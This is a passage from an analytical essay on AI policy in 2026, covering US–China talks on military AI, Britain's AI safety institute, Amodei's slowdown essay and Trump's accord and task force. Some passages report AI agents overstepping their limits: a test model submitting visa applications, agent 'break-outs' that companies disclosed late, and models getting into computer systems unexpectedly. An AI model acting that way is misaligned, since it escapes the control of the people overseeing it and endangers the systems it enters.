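On 10 November Bessent said Trump's next meeting with Xi would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese firms rent abroad. The United States was trying to keep its lead while negotiating, as the Interim Committee had recommended in 1945.

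Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is much broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

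It also has weaker support. The Chinese report of the meeting, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for cooperation so that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention a military agreement. Xi may have agreed to more than his officials published, or Bessent may have mistaken a general remark for a specific promise. Khrushchev and Kennedy's misunderstanding over inspections in 1962 may have begun the same way.

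Trump's position is also unclear. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he told Fox News that both leaders want regulations, at about the time he was telling the Asian and Pacific summit that America would not allow international regulation to stifle AI. He may want only national rules. If so, he and Xi could exchange warnings and information but not set up a body like the one the October letter proposed.

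Nobody outside a military headquarters can easily tell whether a person or a computer chose a target, and a commander who approves a computer's proposal in two seconds is still technically involved in the decision. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or be monitored.

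China's commerce ministry said the next AI dialogue would take place before the end of November (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by 28 November. Veja reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

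## Since 2023: National advisers, safety institutes and company heads on AI

The scientific panels on AI write for all governments and leave policy to others. Each head of government still needs someone to explain AI, and since 2023 the heads of AI companies have often been among the first to do so.

### London, 2023

On 24 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. The government's summary of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. Six days later the three company heads, along with Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others, signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sunak said the government was looking at the matter very carefully. In early June he announced in Washington that Britain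 would host a summit on AI safety.

Two technology investors did much of the work that followed. Matt Clifford, who ran a firm that backs start-ups, became one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. Ian Hogarth, who had published a newspaper essay in April calling for a slowdown in the race towards "God-like AI", became chair of a new government taskforce in June, with a £100 million budget and direct access to the prime minister. He had reportedly invested in Anthropic and other AI companies and agreed to measures to limit the conflict of interest. He appointed Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to the taskforce's advisory board.

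It is hard to say which of these people persuaded Sunak, or how much persuading he needed. He wanted Britain to matter in a technology that American companies dominated, and a summit was an easy way to do that. He could agree to it almost alone, as Roosevelt could with Einstein's request. Critics complained that he was listening to investors and company heads worried about a distant catastrophe, and neglecting people AI was already harming.

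In October Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI safety institute, a state body to test advanced systems. He said the companies should not be left to "mark their own homework", but he saw no reason to rush into regulation. At the Bletchley summit the following week, leading companies voluntarily agreed to let governments test models before release. Sunak's response to the company heads' warning gave the government a way to check some of what they told it, but did not limit what they could build.

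The institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Formally, its findings go to the technology secretary, who decides whether to take them further. It gained a more direct route to the prime minister in 2025, when Keir Starmer chose Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, as his AI adviser. That arrangement depends on who is prime minister, and by September 2026 that was Andy Burnham. The institute publishes many of its test results, but the government does not normally publish advice to ministers, so outsiders often can't tell what ministers concluded from them.

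### Amodei's appeal and Trump's answer

The AI companies and President Trump were still on good terms in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed his new order on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems). Anthropic called it "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI".

Early in September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said that the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, or "pace", its most advanced work. He wanted companies to bring in outside evaluators and coordinate on speed, and he wanted countries to cooperate. Altman agreed.

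Part of the essay was about China. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes Amodei as wanting to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that the democracies would have time to slow down. China's foreign ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupted global governance of AI. A Chinese official could reasonably read the proposal as a request to stay behind. Bohr had warned in 1945 that a rival would see this kind of proposal as coercion if it came when the race was well advanced.

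Trump responded quickly. On 13 September he acknowledged a need for some regulation, gave no details, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He then phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who put him on speaker at a technology summit in Los Angeles. Trump told the summit that "the robots will not be taking over" and called the whole thing a hoax. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* adds that he conceded "we have to be careful". On social media he called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China.

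These remarks are a poor guide to what Trump understood, because he was speaking to a friendly audience and had reduced a proposal about evaluators and pace to a fantasy about robots. He did clearly grasp the competition with China. Fear of a rival gave him a reason to refuse, whereas in 1939 it had led Roosevelt to approve what the scientists wanted.

The following week Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI. The heads of OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google attended his state dinner for Xi on 24 September, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026). Amodei dined with Trump three days later. There is no public record of what either man said, nor is there one of Bohr's talk with Roosevelt, though Bohr did report on it.

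Trump also heard opposing advice. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a collective slowdown, saying that every company had "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a pace that let it train its models safely. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and called the fears a Chinese psychological operation.

### The accord of 29 September

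Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a lunch on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The executives also promised to meet regularly to set best practices, according to NDTV. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed.

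The accord includes the outside scrutiny Amodei had asked for, and Trump signed it two weeks after calling the danger a hoax. But it does not require anyone to slow down and does not mention other countries. Only the part a company could carry out by itself survived. A promise to hire auditors requires nothing of Trump, whereas a coordinated slowdown would have needed him to protect the companies from competition law at home and to bargain with Xi abroad.

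### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four has worked as an AI researcher. Trump said in his announcement that they would report to "the President of the United States (ME!)" and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (quoted in Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*).

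The task force is therefore a very short channel, but it is fragile because it has no authority in law, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, similarly complained that it lacks backing from Congress. A president who loses interest can stop calling the meetings, much as Nixon got rid of his science committee.

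At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to report to Trump. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the subjects as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible harm from too much regulation. The list does not include international agreements. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

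Much of the task force's work concerns incidents. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Michael is designing a system through which companies would tell the government early about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The charter also raises the possibility of making such reports compulsory. Although nobody has presented it that way, this work matters for international control because Washington must learn of an accident before it can report it to Beijing through their new incident channel.

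On 12 November Trump's AI task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered cyberattacks without fear of legal trouble. The law protecting companies that share such information was due to lapse the next month, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

### The science council's report

The task force also commissioned a report on risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civil and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last topic is closest to Bengio and Hinton's concerns. So a president who had dismissed the danger of losing control of AI now had a formal body studying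 it, which the open letters had not achieved.

That body's membership is less encouraging. Its co-chairs are the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, and its members include Huang, Zuckerberg and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD (TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team tasked with keeping the US safe*). The heads of two companies that signed the accord therefore sit on the council that will assess the risk. Sacks is also an outside participant in the task force that will receive the report. Eisenhower's science committee had its own loyalties, since many members had built weapons, but they did not own the laboratories whose claims they examined.

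The report may still be useful, because Huang knows a great deal about computing hardware and the council can call on outside scientists, who may end up writing most of the text. Readers could better judge the part on model control if they knew who drafted it and whether independent researchers could dispute it before publication. The council does not appear to have published anything by early December 2026. Its report would have to arrive by mid-February to affect the task force's conclusions.

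Officials settled the details of the accord without waiting for it. On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they would stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, all by 31 December. They promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and said they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

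The dates make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promises, which was hard in September. They do not settle what auditors must look for or what happens after a bad audit, and a company that hires its auditor can also replace it.

### The testing centre

The American government does have a small centre in the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Biden's administration set it up as the counterpart of Britain's institute, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found it struggling that November. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling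 in.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so their account is unconfirmed.

Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was for nonpartisan experts to make policy in the public interest. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, thought the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and makes privacy and consumer protection lower priorities. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

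Both could easily be right. A direct line to the White House would have helped Woodruff get his corrections on the X-ray laser past his director. But nothing protected his right to send them, and an informal arrangement does not protect the centre's staff either, so they would have access only as long as their findings were welcome.

Publishing results would be a partial safeguard, since officials cannot quietly change a result that anyone can read. But the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports by August, when Congress began asking why. The new reporting arrangement probably came later, since the former officials described it in November as recent, so it is unlikely to be why the reports stopped. A lack of staff and leadership may be as good an explanation as political pressure.

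Testing has some problems that more money would not solve. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older tests check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight after making a serious mistake, and testers will miss the mistake unless they examine every step. There is no standard procedure for this yet. A head of government who hears that a system "passed" may need to ask whether the test examined every step or only the result.

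### Beijing

Xi has spoken about the danger more directly than Trump. In June 2026 he warned of a "loss of control" of AI, and in July he said countries must work together to "ensure that AI is always under human control", as CBS News reports. Nobody seems to have published evidence of who advised him on either statement.

A few channels to Xi Jinping are on record. One is the study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, where an expert lectures to Xi and his colleagues. Zheng Nanning, an engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at the session on AI in April 2025, and Xi afterwards called for systems to give early warning of AI risks and respond to emergencies. Official reports of these sessions give Xi's remarks at length but hardly anything of what the expert told him.

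In June 2024 Xi wrote a public letter to Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner who attends the scientists' dialogues, praising his twenty years of teaching in China. Western commentators have inferred that Xi takes Yao's fears about AI seriously. They may be right, but a letter about teaching is weak evidence of that.

The wording of the July statement is easier to trace, and it is not evidence of a new adviser. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, already said that AI should always remain under human control, and the scientists' dialogues began only that month. Chinese regulators' guidance on AI safety has also discussed loss of control since 2024. An official speechwriter could have taken both of Xi's warnings from existing government documents, even if no scientist spoke to Xi that year.

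Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote in a paper he shared with CBS News that the danger of human extinction from AI was "growing by the day". Other specialists in China are more cautious about what to ask for. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubted that a coordinated slowdown or a "grand international agreement" was the right way to engage the Chinese government. She suggested instead sharing cybersecurity practices, keeping AI away from terrorists, and holding technical talks between junior officials.

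Her caution fits what the government has done. According to Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, Beijing rejects calls to slow development as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". Xi can believe that people might lose control of AI and still not want to limit it, just as Truman built the hydrogen bomb knowing what it might do. Foreign scientists who take Xi's warnings as support for international control are probably assuming too much.

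### Company heads as messengers

Amodei, Altman and Huang can get a meal or a telephone call with a president, which most scientists cannot. They also know things that outsiders do not, because a company can observe its own model's behaviour months before release. Amodei and Hassabis are scientists themselves, so they can explain that behaviour.

The company heads profit from AI systems, but their financial interests differ. Huang sells chips to nearly everyone, so a slowdown would mean fewer orders for him, while Zuckerberg's company would lose the chance to catch the leaders. Anthropic is one of those leaders, so a coordinated pace might protect its position, and strict rules might burden smaller rivals more. A warning that a product could overpower humanity is also indirectly a claim about how good the product is. But Amodei called for limits on work that earns his company money, and many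 investors would rather he had kept quiet.

A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows how much a messenger's motive matters. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger is serious. How much a warning should change that estimate depends on how likely the messenger would have been to give it even if the danger were not serious.

| Messenger | Chance of warning if the danger is serious | Chance of warning if it is not | What the leader should then believe |
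|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from warning | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Loses from warning | 40% | 5% | 67% |

A leader should give considerable weight to a warning from someone who loses by giving it, but little if that person gains. The dispute over Amodei is largely about whether he gains or loses by his warnings. Trump treated them as though Amodei gained by them, or worse. Coxon is easier to class as someone who lost, because he gave up his job, though he knew less than Amodei about the industry as a whole.

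Company heads are also slow to disclose particular incidents. According to CNA, they often reported the agent break-outs of 2026 weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found out. This record supports consulting company heads as long as somebody else can check what they say. Sunak created a body to do that a few months after he met them. Trump has met them more often, but the American body that could check their statements has a smaller budget and no permanent director.

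### Campaigns for a treaty or a ban

Campaigners without this access have approached legislators. ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, wants governments to ban superintelligence, which it defines as swarms of autonomous systems that no human can control. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says ControlAI has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. He also says that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced the world's first bill for such a ban on 8 September, and that within three days of Coxon's warning, over 70 parliamentarians called on Burnham to adopt ControlAI's bill.

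It is much harder to check whether the campaign changed anyone's mind than to check a bill or a list of signatures. Judging by Miotti's own account, Coxon's resignation seems to have been responsible for much of the effect. Sharing a draft with an office does not mean that anybody there supports it. In Britain, a bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law unless the government takes it up.

Instead of a global regulator, Miotti wants a group of countries to ban superintelligence at home, seek agreements with others, and deter the rest, using the West's hold over advanced chips. These countries could use that hold to punish a country that cheated or make cheating more expensive. It would be less useful for discovering what engineers were doing with chips they already had, so the plan still needs a way to verify compliance.

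Work in Congress may have more effect from January 2027, when Democrats are due to take control of both houses. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto, and Congress cannot negotiate with China in his place.

The activist Rufo Guerreschi founded the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI in 2024, and wants Trump and Xi to lead a treaty that would prevent superintelligence. He plans to win over about a dozen people who might sway Trump, among them Vice President J. D. Vance, Altman, Elon Musk and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In an appeal for money and introductions, he described a "persuasion tour" of the United States in October 2025 and a memorandum of more than 350 pages that profiles these people. The coalition was spending about $7,500 a month.

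Guerreschi writes that most of these people are "privately uncomfortable" with an unrestrained race. He bases this on more than 500 published articles and videos, which are poor evidence of private views. He lists the coalition's advisers, member organisations and spending, but does not claim that anyone he hopes will carry the message to Trump has agreed to. Some of them have since taken a public position. According to Miotti, Vance, who sits on the task force, told companies that anyone building "Frankenstein" should stop. No independent evidence connects that remark to either campaign.

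The method is much the same as Szilard's in 1939. Szilard needed only one introduction to reach Sachs, who already knew Roosevelt, while Guerreschi was still asking his readers whether they knew anyone who knew the people around Trump.
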